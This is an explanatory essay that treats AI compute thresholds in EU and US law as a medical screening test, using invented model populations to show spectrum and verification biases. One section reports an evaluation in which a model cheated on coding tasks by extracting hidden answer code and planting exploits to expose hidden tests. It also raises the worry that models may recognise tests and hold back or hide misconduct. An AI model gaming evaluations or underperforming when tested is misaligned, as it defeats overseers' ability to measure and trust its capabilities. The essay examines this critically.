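# Spectrum bias and verification bias in compute-based screening of AI models

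## A compute threshold read as a screening test

Several laws select AI models for closer scrutiny based on how much computation was used to train them. Developers whose models exceed a set amount have far more duties than other developers. In the European Union, these extra duties include testing the model for dangerous capabilities. This resembles medical screening, in which many people take a cheap test that identifies the few who go on to take an expensive one.

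Medical researchers have long known two ways of misjudging a screening test. Spectrum bias occurs when accuracy figures from one mix of cases are applied to a different mix. A test that performs well on very ill hospital patients, for example, may do much worse on the general public. Verification bias occurs when the screening result influences which cases are checked thoroughly. If doctors follow up only the positive results, they learn how many of those were false alarms but almost nothing about the illnesses the test missed. Claims about how well compute thresholds work look open to both errors. However, no published work appears to apply either term to compute thresholds, so the parallel is an inference from diagnostic medicine, and each step needs its own support.

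### Training compute and the two stages

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations, the kind of arithmetic that most AI training consists of). *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of an Nvidia A100, an AI chip rated at 312 trillion operations a second. At that speed, it performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week. A total of 10^25 operations would keep roughly 53,000 of these chips busy for a week, or a thousand for a year. Real training runs take longer because chips fall short of their rated speed. Heim and Koessler estimate that the computing costs about $7 million for 10^25 operations and $70 million for 10^26. These 2024 figures assume a rental price that Heim and Koessler call optimistic, and they exclude salaries and everything before the final training run.

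A developer can estimate a model's training compute before training starts, from the model's design and the amount of data, and can calculate it more accurately once training ends. Testing what the model can do takes longer and requires the finished model. Heim and Koessler recommend that evaluators also fine-tune the model (train it further for particular tasks) and apply other enhancements to bring out its full capabilities. Because evaluation takes more work and has to come later, developers measure compute for every model, and evaluators then test only the models above the threshold.

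### The thresholds in December 2026

| Rule | Training compute above | Standing | What follows for the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, presumption of systemic risk | 10^25 FLOP | In force | Notification, model evaluation, risk mitigation, incident reports, cybersecurity |
| EU guidelines, indicative criterion for a general-purpose model | 10^23 FLOP, plus general abilities | Draft guidelines of July 2025 | Documentation, summary of training data, copyright policy |
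| California SB 53 | 10^26 operations | In force since January 2026 | Transparency and incident reports; risk assessments for large developers |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 operations | From 1 January 2027 | Much the same, plus registration for large developers |
| Illinois SB 315 | 10^26 operations | From 1 January 2027 | Similar, plus independent audits |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 operations (10^23 for mainly biological data) | Revoked | Reports to the federal government |

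The EU's threshold is the lowest of those that lead to an evaluation. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high impact capabilities", and so poses systemic risk, unless its provider shows otherwise. Ansari's *Beyond Training* (2026), a study of ways to govern AI models after training, lists this threshold as in force. The amendment of July 2026 postponed other parts of the Act but left the rules for general-purpose models on their original timetable, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The threshold uses compute as a proxy for capability. The European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) describes the Act as regulating these models "according to their capabilities".

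The EU uses its lower threshold, 10^23 FLOP, to help determine which models fall under its rules for general-purpose AI (GPAI). artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025) summarises the Commission's draft guidelines of July 2025. A model qualifies if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. A model above the threshold still falls outside the rules if it only performs a specialised task, such as transcribing speech or forecasting the weather.

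The three American states share one definition of a frontier model. AGORA's archive copy of the California statute, *California SB 53 September 2025 (Artificial intelligence models)* (2025), defines it as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. A foundation model must have broad training data, general output and a wide range of possible tasks. The New York State Senate's bill text for the amended RAISE Act repeats the definition word for word, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) gives the same figure for Illinois. Only California's law already applies. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*, it took effect in January 2026, and the other two take effect in 2027.

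California and New York require every developer of a frontier model to publish a short transparency report and report serious incidents. Only developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also assess whether the model could pose a catastrophic risk and publish a summary of the results. A small company with a very large model could therefore exceed the compute threshold in either state without having to assess the model for dangerous capabilities.

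New York's legislature also dropped a clause that would have covered some smaller models. A&O Shearman's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety And Education Act* (2026) describes the version the governor signed in December 2025, which covered models distilled from a frontier model if the distillation cost more than $5 million in compute. Distillation means training a small model on a larger one or on its output. The amended definition does not mention distillation.

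The 10^26 figure comes from President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which Ansari lists as revoked. The order required companies to report to the government on models above 10^26 operations, or above 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. As of July 2024, no company had officially reported a model above the higher figure, according to Heim and Koessler. A later federal order on a voluntary regime for frontier models set no figure and left the choice to the director of the National Security Agency, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. The law firm counts only "a handful" of models above 10^26 today and cites a projection of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

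Two rules with the same compute threshold can flag different models if they count different operations. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, the one large run that produces the base model. They argue that the known statistical links between compute and performance describe pre-training, that fine-tuning usually came to about 1% of the pre-training total, and that a fresh count for every fine-tuned version would burden developers for little gain. California and New York, by contrast, add fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by reward) to the total. The EU guidelines include compute used to generate artificial training data and, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu, accept an estimate within 30% of the true total. A run that used 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP could therefore be acceptably estimated at 0.9 × 10^25, below the 10^25 threshold.

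A 30% error is small next to another uncertainty that Heim and Koessler acknowledge. They cite estimates that enhancements after pre-training can improve a model by as much as training it with five to twenty times the compute would. These enhancements have tended to use few operations, so including them adds little to the compute count.

### The case for an initial filter

Heim and Koessler nonetheless defend compute thresholds for one limited purpose, though they call compute "a very crude proxy for risk". Training compute correlates with a model's loss, the error score that training reduces. Loss correlates with capabilities, and capabilities correlate with risk, but none of the three correlations is tight. Larger models have done worse than smaller ones on some tasks, and a model's capabilities can jump suddenly while its loss falls smoothly. Risk also depends on factors outside the model,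 such as how many people want to misuse it and how well society can absorb an attack.

They argue for using compute anyway, mostly because a regulator can learn it early and verify it. Estimates of risk and evaluations of capability track danger better, but nobody can carry them out before a model exists, and before release nobody knows how many users it will have. A cloud company that rents out the chips can confirm the compute figure without seeing the model's design or data. The figure is also hard to game, because using less compute with the same training methods makes the model weaker, while a developer can hold down a benchmark score without weakening the model much. And because compute costs money, a high threshold does not affect small companies. California's legislature gives this last reason in the opening findings of SB 53, where it writes of "avoiding burdening smaller companies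 behind the frontier".

From this they conclude that a crude measurement should trigger duties that are cheap and easy to undo, while a good one may trigger duties that are expensive and final. Regulators should therefore use compute to choose which models to scrutinize, and use the results of that scrutiny to choose which safeguards a developer must adopt. Some precautions, such as protecting the model from theft, can start when the model crosses the threshold, as long as the developer may drop them once evaluations show they aren't needed. Regulators in other fields already work this way. The US Environmental Protection Agency begins an ecological risk assessment by checking whether a contaminant exceeds a certain concentration, and goes further only if it does. The EU's Digital Services Act requires risk assessments from online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

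Critics dispute the first link in the chain. The computer scientist Sara Hooker, whose 2024 critique both papers discuss, doubts that the relationship between compute and risk is stable enough to base regulation on. Ansari argues that capability increasingly comes from computation at the time of use. An ability that takes 10^26 training operations in a model that answers in a single pass may take only 10^24 in a model that reasons at length or samples many answers, and a threshold on training compute misses this difference. Ansari still keeps the threshold as a "pre-screen", which is close to the position of Heim and Koessler, who concede that some low-compute models could present significant risks and expect other regulation to deal with part of that problem.

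The defenders and at least this critic agree on an easily applied first stage followed by a better assessment. They disagree about how much the first stage misses. Heim and Koessler write that the filter removes the much larger fraction of models that are "highly unlikely to pose risks of large-scale societal harm". This is a claim about a test's accuracy, which diagnostic medicine has exact terms to describe.

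### The parts of a diagnostic study

Bowel cancer screening is a close comparison because it also turns a continuous quantity into a yes or a no. A laboratory measures the concentration of blood in a stool sample, and people above a set level go on to have a colonoscopy.

| Part of a diagnostic study | Bowel-cancer screening | Compute screen |
|---|---|---|
| Population | The adults who take the test | The AI models in question |
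| Target condition | Bowel cancer | A named dangerous capability |
| Screening measurement | Blood in a stool sample | Training compute |
| Cut-off | A set concentration | 10^25 or 10^26 operations |
| Positive result | Blood above the cut-off | A flagged model |
| Reference standard | Colonoscopy | A capability evaluation |

A compute screen is a rule that flags a model for further scrutiny when its training compute exceeds a set threshold. The reference standard is the more thorough check that people take as showing whether the target condition is present. A hazardous model is one that has the target condition, whether or not anyone has detected it. Detection is not part of the definition, since a capability evaluation can be wrong.

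An "unflagged" model is one that falls below the threshold, not necessarily one that someone has examined and found safe. California's legislature acknowledged this in SB 53, finding that models "behind the frontier may pose significant catastrophic risk" in the future and that new legislation might then be necessary.

The EU's rules differ from medical screening more than the table suggests. In medicine, a positive screening result is a reason for further testing, not a diagnosis. In the EU, a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is legally classed as a systemic-risk model from the start. Its provider may contest this classification with evidence such as benchmark results, but the duties that come with it continue to apply while the Commission considers the case.

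The 10^23 criterion and the requirement of general abilities together determine which models belong to the population being screened, much as an age limit determines who is invited to screening. The criterion therefore has no counterpart in the "cut-off" row. In the American states, the definition of a foundation model determines the population. A highly specialised model can fall outside these laws whatever its compute.

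### An invented population

Calculating a screen's accuracy requires knowing the true condition of every model, including those nobody examined. Because no such complete record exists, the following example uses an invented population of 1,000 models and assumes a single target condition. Its numbers are not estimates for real models or for any particular legal threshold.

Class A holds 100 large general models, the kind compute thresholds are meant for. Class B holds 500 models that are distilled or otherwise built to get much capability from little compute. Class C holds 400 specialised scientific models, such as tools that predict the shapes of proteins. Heim and Koessler report that such biological tools generally need about a hundredth of the training compute of general-purpose models, so the screen could plausibly flag none of them.

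| Class | Models | Hazardous | Hazardous and flagged | Not hazardous | Not hazardous but flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: large general models | 100 | 40 | 36 | 60 | 18 |
| B: distilled or compute-efficient models | 500 | 20 | 2 | 480 | 4 |
| C: specialised scientific models | 400 | 10 | 0 | 390 | 0 |
| All | 1,000 | 70 | 38 | 930 | 22 |

The count includes class C even though the laws might not cover it, because a specialised model can be dangerous without meeting any definition of a general model. Sorting all 1,000 models by the screen's result and by their true condition gives the two-by-two table used in diagnostic studies.

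| | Hazardous | Not hazardous | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 38 | 22 | 60 |
| Unflagged | 32 | 908 | 940 |
| Total | 70 | 930 | 1,000 |

Prevalence is the share of all models that are hazardous, which here is 70 of 1,000, or 7%. Four measures of accuracy come from the same table and differ in their denominators.

| Measure | Definition | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | Share of hazardous models that the screen flags | 38 / 70 | 54% |
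| Specificity | Share of non-hazardous models that the screen leaves unflagged | 908 / 930 | 98% |
| Positive predictive value | Share of flagged models that are hazardous | 38 / 60 | 63% |
| Negative predictive value | Share of unflagged models that are not hazardous | 908 / 940 | 97% |

Sensitivity and specificity are calculated within the columns of the two-by-two table, which group models by true condition, while the predictive values are calculated within the rows, which group them by test result. A regulator deciding whether evaluations are worth running needs the positive predictive value, which is 38 out of 60 here because 38 of the 60 models that go on to evaluation have the capability. A member of the public who wants to know what share of dangerous models the threshold misses needs the sensitivity.

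The negative predictive value is the easiest of the four to misread. The threshold catches 38 of the 70 hazardous models and misses the other 32, or 46%. Those 32 make up only 3% of the 940 models below the threshold, so a regulator could truthfully announce that 97% of the models below it are not hazardous. Many listeners would take this to mean that the threshold catches nearly all the hazardous models.

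The negative predictive value of 97% is high mostly because hazardous models are rare. If a regulator set the threshold so high that it flagged nothing, sensitivity would be zero, but 930 of the 1,000 unflagged models would still be harmless, giving a negative predictive value of 93%. The screen in the example raises that figure by less than four percentage points.

The general relationship follows from the definitions. The share of unflagged models that are hazardous equals

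(1 − sensitivity) × prevalence / [(1 − sensitivity) × prevalence + specificity × (1 − prevalence)].

With the invented figures, the share of screen-negative models that are hazardous is 0.457 × 0.07 divided by (0.457 × 0.07 + 0.976 × 0.93), or about 0.032 / 0.940 = 3.4%. Prevalence multiplies the whole numerator, so a low prevalence keeps the result small even for a poor screen. If prevalence halves to 3.5% while sensitivity and specificity stay fixed, the negative predictive value rises to 98% and the positive predictive value drops from 63% to 45%. The screen still misses 46% of the hazardous models.

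Heim and Koessler's sentence about the models that the filter removes reads as a claim about negative predictive value. In the invented population it would be a fair description, since an unflagged model has on average a 3.4% chance of being hazardous. But the critics are concerned with sensitivity, and the sentence could be true whether the threshold catches most of the dangerous models or about half.

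In a first-stage screen, missed models matter more than false alarms because the evaluations that follow can correct only the false alarms. Perfect evaluations would clear the 22 harmless models in the flagged group, though the developers would lose some time and money. A hazardous model that the screen missed would not be evaluated. The sensitivity of the two stages together is the sensitivity of the screen multiplied by the share of flagged hazardous models that the evaluations detect. It is 49% if the evaluations detect nine in ten, and it cannot exceed the screen's own 54%, which it reaches if the evaluations are perfect.

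A regulator who wants the screen to catch more dangerous models can lower the threshold, which also flags more harmless ones, or add another way to flag models. In the EU, the Commission may designate a model below 10^25 FLOP as posing systemic risk, for instance after an alert from the AI Act's scientific panel. How much this helps depends on whether anyone examines unflagged models closely enough to raise an alert.

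## What the screen is supposed to detect, and how anyone would know

Every accuracy figure for the invented population of 1,000 models relied on a column headed "hazardous". To fill in that column for real models, a regulator first has to define "hazardous". Without a definition, "the threshold catches 54% of hazardous models" has no definite meaning. Someone then has to find out which models meet the definition, using imperfect methods.

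### Three candidates for the target condition

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) distinguishes three quantities on which a regulator could set a limit: training compute, capability and risk, defined as the combination of the likelihood and severity of harm. A compute screen already measures compute, so its target has to be some form of capability or harm.

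One possible target is a named dangerous capability, such as the ability to guide a beginner through producing a virus. Several AI companies already base their safety policies on such capabilities, in areas including biological weapons, cyberattacks and autonomy. A usable definition needs a lot of detail, including who the user is, what tools the model has and how often it must succeed. But once a regulator settles these details, a model with the capability will still meet the definition whatever other developers release.

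The AI Act uses a relative standard instead. Article 3 defines "high-impact capabilities" as those that match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. In its July 2025 guidelines, the European Commission (2025) confirms that this level is not fixed and expects it to change as capabilities increase. A model can therefore stop qualifying without changing. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, call this a "moving target problem", because the model's risks and uses do not change when it loses the classification. They add that if progress stalls, it becomes unclear which models count as the most advanced.

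Most people ultimately care about harm in the world, but harm is hard to treat as a property of a model because it also depends on the model's users and on society's defences. Some harms come from models well behind the frontier. Hacker and colleagues cite image generators that produce fake nudes and older AI systems that cause recurring failures in banks. The AI Act takes some account of a model's reach when the Commission designates models individually. Annex XIII, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, presumes a high market impact once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to a model.

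The same threshold can have a very different sensitivity for each of these targets. The table below keeps the same 1,000 models and the same 60 that the screen flags, and changes only the target condition. The models and all the numbers are invented.

| Target condition | Models that have it | Of these, flagged | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A named dangerous capability | 70 | 38 | 54% | 63% |
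| Capabilities matching the most advanced models | 16 | 15 | 94% | 25% |
| Contribution to serious harm within two years | 50 | 10 | 20% | 17% |

The order of the sensitivities is plausible, though real data could overturn it. Developers of the most advanced models tend to use the most compute, so a compute screen should find those models easily. A distilled or specialised model may have a particular dangerous capability without much compute. Harm depends heavily on users, and a model trained with little compute can have many. The 94% and 20% figures could both be correct for the same threshold.

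Under the relative standard, the screen's accuracy can also change even if existing models stay the same. Suppose developers release five new models, all above the threshold and clearly better than the 16 in the table. Only those five now match the most advanced models. The screen flags all five, so its sensitivity rises from 94% to 100%, but its positive predictive value drops from 25% to 8%, or five of the 65 models now flagged. The one frontier-level model that the screen had missed no longer counts as a miss, although nobody has examined it or made it safer. A regulator could restore the positive predictive value by raising the threshold. *Article 51*, as published by the European Commission, requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art.

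Lawyers also disagree about whether safeguards affect the EU's target condition. The Commission says in its guidelines that a provider cannot escape classification by pointing to measures that reduce a model's risk, because the underlying model still poses the risk. Hacker and colleagues read the Act as requiring systemic risk in addition to high-impact capabilities, and a model with near-perfect safeguards might not present systemic risk. If the screen flags such a model, the Commission would count it as a correct detection, while Hacker and colleagues would count it as a false alarm.

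A named capability is the most workable of the three for judging a screen, because it doesn't change as the frontier advances and evaluators can test for it before release. Koessler and colleagues prefer risk in principle because it concerns harm directly, but they consider current risk estimates too unreliable and recommend that companies rely mainly on capability thresholds for now. However, even a screen that detected the capability perfectly would not show how much harm the flagged models will do.

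### Why legal status cannot confirm the threshold

In medicine, incorporation bias occurs when the test under study forms part of the reference standard. Pavlou, Kurtz and Song (2021), in *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, explain that this makes both sensitivity and specificity look better than they are. Their example is a study of how well X-rays and CT scans detect faults in shunts, the tubes that drain excess fluid from around the brain. The researchers counted a shunt as faulty if neurosurgeons decided to operate on it. But the surgeons had looked at the scans before deciding, so some agreement between the scans and the reference standard was inevitable.

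Anyone who uses the EU's legal classification to check its compute threshold would make the same error. The classification rests on the presumption that a model above 10^25 FLOP has high-impact capabilities. The Act also allows for other indicators and benchmarks, but in July 2025 the Commission had not yet specified any, so compute was the only trigger for the presumption. If nobody contests a classification and the Commission designates no further models, the classified models are the same as the models above the threshold. Measured against that list, the threshold would have 100% sensitivity and specificity at any value.

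The European Commission's *Article 52* lets a provider contest the presumption by submitting arguments with its notification that its model, exceptionally, does not present systemic risk. The provider bears the burden of proof. The guidelines call for actual or forecast benchmark results, and strongly recommend adding details such as the model's architecture, size and training data. The Commission then decides whether the arguments "manifestly" call the presumption into question. The classification stands if the Commission rejects the arguments and ends if it accepts them, though the provider must notify it again if the relevant facts change substantially.

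These decisions would contain some independent information, since benchmark results can count against the presumption. But under the guidelines, the Commission should also consider how far the model's training compute exceeds the threshold, so compute influences the reference standard a second time. The law firm DLA Piper notes that it can be difficult to show that a model lacks capabilities that might yet emerge. A provider may also accept the classification because contesting it is too much trouble, and the lack of a challenge would then look like a correct detection.

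A few successful challenges would barely change the result. Suppose providers persuade the Commission to remove four of the 60 flagged models in the invented population, and the Commission designates two models from below the threshold. The final list then has 58 models, 56 of which the threshold flagged. Someone who took the list as the truth would report a sensitivity of 97% and a positive predictive value of 93%, although the real figures for the named capability are still 54% and 63%.

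A model that falls behind the frontier also has no obvious way to lose its legal status. Under Article 52, the provider submits its arguments against classification with the notification, and only models that the Commission has designated individually can be reassessed later. An ageing model above the threshold may therefore keep its status even when it no longer fits the definition. This is another reason not to treat the status as a measurement.

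### Evaluations as an imperfect reference standard

A capability evaluation avoids this circularity if the evaluators ignore training compute when they score it, but it can still be wrong. Pavlou and colleagues write that reference standards rarely separate the two groups perfectly, and they call the resulting error misclassification bias. In one study of chest scans for COVID-19, researchers used a single PCR test as the reference and calculated a specificity of only 25% for the scans. PCR tests can miss early infections, and the researchers acknowledged that some of the scans' apparent false alarms may have been correct.

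The size of the distortion follows from the reference standard's own accuracy. Let p be the share of a group of models that are truly hazardous, and let Se(ref) and Sp(ref) be the sensitivity and specificity of the evaluation. Positive results come from two places. The evaluation correctly identifies a share Se(ref) of the hazardous models, which contributes p × Se(ref). It also raises false alarms on a share 1 − Sp(ref) of the rest, which contributes (1 − p) × (1 − Sp(ref)). Adding these gives

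observed positives = p × Se(ref) + (1 − p) × (1 − Sp(ref)).

Of the 60 flagged models in the invented population, 38 are hazardous, so p is 0.633. If an evaluation finds half of the hazardous models and raises no false alarms, the observed share is 0.633 × 0.5 + 0.367 × 0 = 0.317, or 19 of the 60. The screen's positive predictive value then appears to be 32% instead of 63%. An observer would conclude that the screen had wrongly flagged 41 models, although 19 of those are hazardous models that the evaluation missed.

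False alarms by the evaluation matter most where hazardous models are rare. Suppose a different evaluation detects every hazardous model but also misclassifies 5% of the harmless ones as hazardous. Among the flagged models, the share classified as hazardous would be 65%, close to the true 63%. Among the 940 unflagged models, the evaluation would detect the 32 hazardous models and misclassify about 45 harmless ones. The share classified as hazardous would be 8%, more than double the true 3.4%, and most of the models classified as hazardous would be harmless.

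Rearranging the formula gives the true share from the observed one:

p = (observed positives − (1 − Sp(ref))) / (Se(ref) + Sp(ref) − 1).

In the first case, the correction turns 0.317 back into 0.633. But it works only if someone knows the evaluation's accuracy, and measuring that requires a better reference standard.

Errors in the evaluation can also make the screen look better than it is. As Pavlou and colleagues explain, the direction of the bias depends on whether the two tests tend to make mistakes on the same cases. Suppose evaluators test all 1,000 models and raise no false alarms. If they miss half of the hazardous models on each side of the threshold, they find 19 above it and 16 below, and the screen's sensitivity still comes out at 54%. But if their tests were designed for large general models and work badly on specialised ones, they might find 34 of the 38 hazardous models above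 the threshold and only 8 of the 32 below it. The apparent sensitivity is then 34 out of 42, or 81%. The screen and the evaluation both missed the other 24 hazardous models below the threshold, and this agreement makes the screen look more accurate than it is.

### One model under three scoring rules

An evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much a result can depend on a scoring decision. METR (2026), an organisation that tests what AI models can do, reported it in June 2026. METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes the test as more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day.

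METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested in the same setup. METR defines cheating as any attempt to score well by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. In another, it put exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. METR's estimate of Sol's time horizon depended on how it treated these attempts.

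| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | None reported |

If a regulator defined a hazardous model as one with a time horizon above 40 hours, roughly a working week, Sol would fall below the threshold under METR's standard method and above it under the other two. None of the three is clearly right. A model that cheats might have been able to solve the task honestly, so counting the attempt as a failure may understate its ability. Counting it as a success treats finding the answer as the same as working it out. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. The target condition also matters, because extracting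 hidden code is poor evidence that a model can write software but better evidence that it can get around restrictions.

METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement, but it concluded that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art and did not reach the "Critical" level for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. It based this on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. The conclusion may well be right, but the trend is the weakest evidence when a model departs from it, and such models are the ones an evaluation most needs to catch. OpenAI also had the right to review and approve the post before publication, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

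METR also observed Sol reasoning about the evaluation environment. A model that recognises a test may hold back its abilities, which would lower Se(ref). METR raises a similar worry about misconduct. It is somewhat reassured that Sol misbehaved openly enough for people to notice, and says it could become more concerned if later models showed much less misconduct, since they might have learned to evade detection. The formula for observed positives has the same ambiguity, because a lower count can mean that fewer models are hazardous or that the evaluation detects fewer of the hazardous ones.

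### Biology benchmarks and a laboratory trial

In biology, the result can depend on whether evaluators test the model alone or a person using it. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, note that leading language models outperform experts on benchmarks of biological knowledge, protocol development and troubleshooting. An evaluator might well conclude from those benchmarks that the models could help a beginner make a virus, an inference that Hong and colleagues tested in a laboratory.

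Researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly gave 77 access to leading language models as well as the internet, while the other 76 had the internet alone. The models ran without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together simulate building a virus from its known genetic sequence. The main outcome was completion of the three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus.

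Four of the 77 people with language models completed all three (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant. On cell culture alone, 69% of the language-model group succeeded, compared with 55% of the internet group, a difference just short of significance. The language-model group also had higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in a statistical model after the trial, they estimated that access to a language model multiplies the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

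The participants' transcripts help explain the gap between the benchmark results and the laboratory results. The models gave usable step-by-step instructions for cell culture but often produced wrong DNA sequences and reagents for the assembly task. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Benchmarks consist mostly of factual questions and short tasks on a computer, so they don't measure whether a novice can get correct instructions from a model or carry them out by hand.

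If the target condition is expert-level knowledge of biology, the benchmarks are a reasonable reference standard, and these models have the condition. The trial is a much better standard if the target is a large increase in what novices can do in a laboratory, and it did not find such an increase. But only nine people completed the main sequence, so the trial had little power to detect a real effect. Its pooled estimate is compatible with anything from a modest reduction in success to more than a doubling.

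The study also tested models from mid-2025, and stronger ones have appeared since. Hong and colleagues needed 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory and published their results about six months after the last session. A regulator could hardly repeat that for every flagged model before its release, and would usually have to rely on the benchmarks.

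## Spectrum bias: why a test's accuracy depends on who is tested

A test's measured accuracy in one group of people may not hold in another, even when researchers have settled on a target condition and have a flawless reference standard. Many doctors long assumed that accuracy would hold across groups. In *On the sensitivity, specificity, and discrimination of diagnostic tests*, Feinstein credits Yerushalmy with introducing the terms sensitivity and specificity in 1947. According to Barton, Ethier and colleagues (2017) in *An ontological analysis of medical Bayesian indicators of performance*, Ledley and Lusted, whose early article applied Bayesian reasoning to medicine, then treated both as depending only on the disease and the test.

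Treating a test's sensitivity and specificity as fixed is convenient because a doctor can then combine the published values with the local prevalence to calculate how likely a patient who tests positive is to have the disease. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research*, a teaching article, still describes the two as "inherently stable measures of test performance", although it adds in brackets that study design and population can make them vary.

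### Bias, effect and prevalence

A study can misrepresent how a test performs in practice if it includes too narrow a range of people with or without the disease. Ransohoff and Feinstein made this observation in 1978 in *Problems of spectrum and bias in evaluating the efficacy of diagnostic tests*, as Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016) recount in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*. If the patients in a study all have advanced disease, the disease is easy to detect. If the comparison group is too healthy, there are few chances for a false alarm. For example, doctors use a blood marker called B-type natriuretic peptide to help diagnose heart failure, but kidney failure can also raise it. A study with no kidney patients in its comparison group would overstate the marker's specificity.

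Later writers drew the phrase "spectrum bias" from Ransohoff and Feinstein's discussion, which did not use it, and applied it to any variation in a test's performance between groups of patients. Mulherin and Miller objected to this usage in 2002 and proposed "spectrum effect" instead. If a test detects 90% of large tumours and 50% of small ones, both figures can be correct, and the difference between them is a spectrum effect. Quoting the 90% figure to people whose tumours are mostly small would be spectrum bias.

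Predictive values depend on prevalence even when sensitivity and specificity stay fixed. Spectrum bias is a separate problem, in which sensitivity and specificity themselves vary with who is tested. An invented example from Usher-Smith and colleagues shows the difference. A family doctor is considering a new test for bacterial infection in patients with upper respiratory symptoms, about 10% of whom have such an infection. One published study compared 40 infected patients from a hospital's ear, nose and throat clinic with 60 patients from its orthopaedic clinic, and reported a sensitivity and specificity of 97% each. Another study tested a cross-section of the general population, where 10% had an infection, and reported a sensitivity of 72% and a specificity of 92%.

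In the hospital study, the test would be positive for about 39 of the 40 infected patients and 2 of the 60 others, so about 95% of the positive results would be correct. The doctor can't use that figure because it depends on the researchers' choice to recruit 40 infected patients for every 60 others. Among 1,000 of the doctor's own patients, 100 have an infection and 900 don't. If the test were as accurate as in the hospital study, it would correctly flag 97 of the 100 and wrongly flag 27 of the 900, so a patient with a positive result would have a 97 in 124, or 78%, chance of being infected.

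That calculation corrects for prevalence but assumes that the doctor's patients resemble the hospital's. With the accuracy from the general population, the test would flag 72 infected patients and 72 uninfected ones, so the chance of infection after a positive result is only 50%. The test would also miss 28 infections instead of 3. The usual correction for prevalence accounts for the drop from 95% to 78%, and spectrum bias accounts for the further drop to 50%.

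### Sensitivity as a weighted average

One way to see how this happens is to divide the people with a disease into classes, such as mild and severe cases. Let D be the number of people with the disease, D(k) the number of them in class k, and Se(k) the test's sensitivity in that class. The test detects Se(k) × D(k) people in class k. Adding up the classes and dividing by D gives the sensitivity for the whole population:

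population sensitivity = Σ w(k) × Se(k), where w(k) = D(k) / D.

The weight w(k) is the class's share of all the people who have the disease. The same reasoning applies to people without it:

population specificity = Σ v(k) × Sp(k),

where v(k) is the class's share of all the people without the disease and Sp(k) is the specificity within the class.

A class's share of the disease can differ greatly from its share of the population. If class k makes up a share q(k) of the population and has prevalence p(k), then

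w(k) = q(k) × p(k) / Σ q(j) × p(j).

A small class can therefore dominate the sensitivity if many of its members are ill, while having little influence on the specificity.

Real data on cervical smear tests show how large the difference can be. Elie and Coste (2008), in *A methodological framework to distinguish spectrum effects from spectrum biases*, reanalysed a French study of 1,781 women. Each woman had a smear test and the reference standard, colposcopy (a close examination of the cervix) followed by a biopsy if the colposcopy revealed abnormalities. Some women had come for routine screening, and others had come to a referral clinic because an earlier smear was abnormal. The target condition included precancerous changes as well as cancer. The last row of the table applies the formulas above to the two groups.

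| Setting | Women | With the condition | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine screening | 1,320 | 70 | 70% | 94% |
| Referral clinic | 461 | 285 | 93% | 60% |
| Both together | 1,781 | 355 | 88% | 90% |

About a quarter of the women came from the referral clinic, but they accounted for 285 of the 355 cases, or 80%. The combined sensitivity is therefore 0.20 × 70% + 0.80 × 93%, or about 88%, which is close to the clinic's figure. Most of the women without the condition came from routine screening, so the combined specificity of 90% is close to the screening figure. The combined figures describe neither group well, because the sensitivity is typical of one group and the specificity is typical of the other.

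Someone who ran a screening programme and relied on the 88% would expect the test to miss about 8 of the 70 cases in the screening group. It actually missed about 21. With two classes, the size of this error follows from a simple expression. If class 1's share of the cases changes from w(1) to w′(1), then

change in sensitivity = (w′(1) − w(1)) × (Se(1) − Se(2)).

The referred women's share falls from 0.80 in the combined group to zero in screening alone. The two sensitivities differ by 23 percentage points, so sensitivity falls by about 18 points. There would be no error if the mix of cases stayed the same or if the test detected both classes equally well. *Spectrum bias*, an article for family doctors, warns that studies tend to report weighted averages across broad populations, although a doctor usually needs the figure for a particular subgroup.

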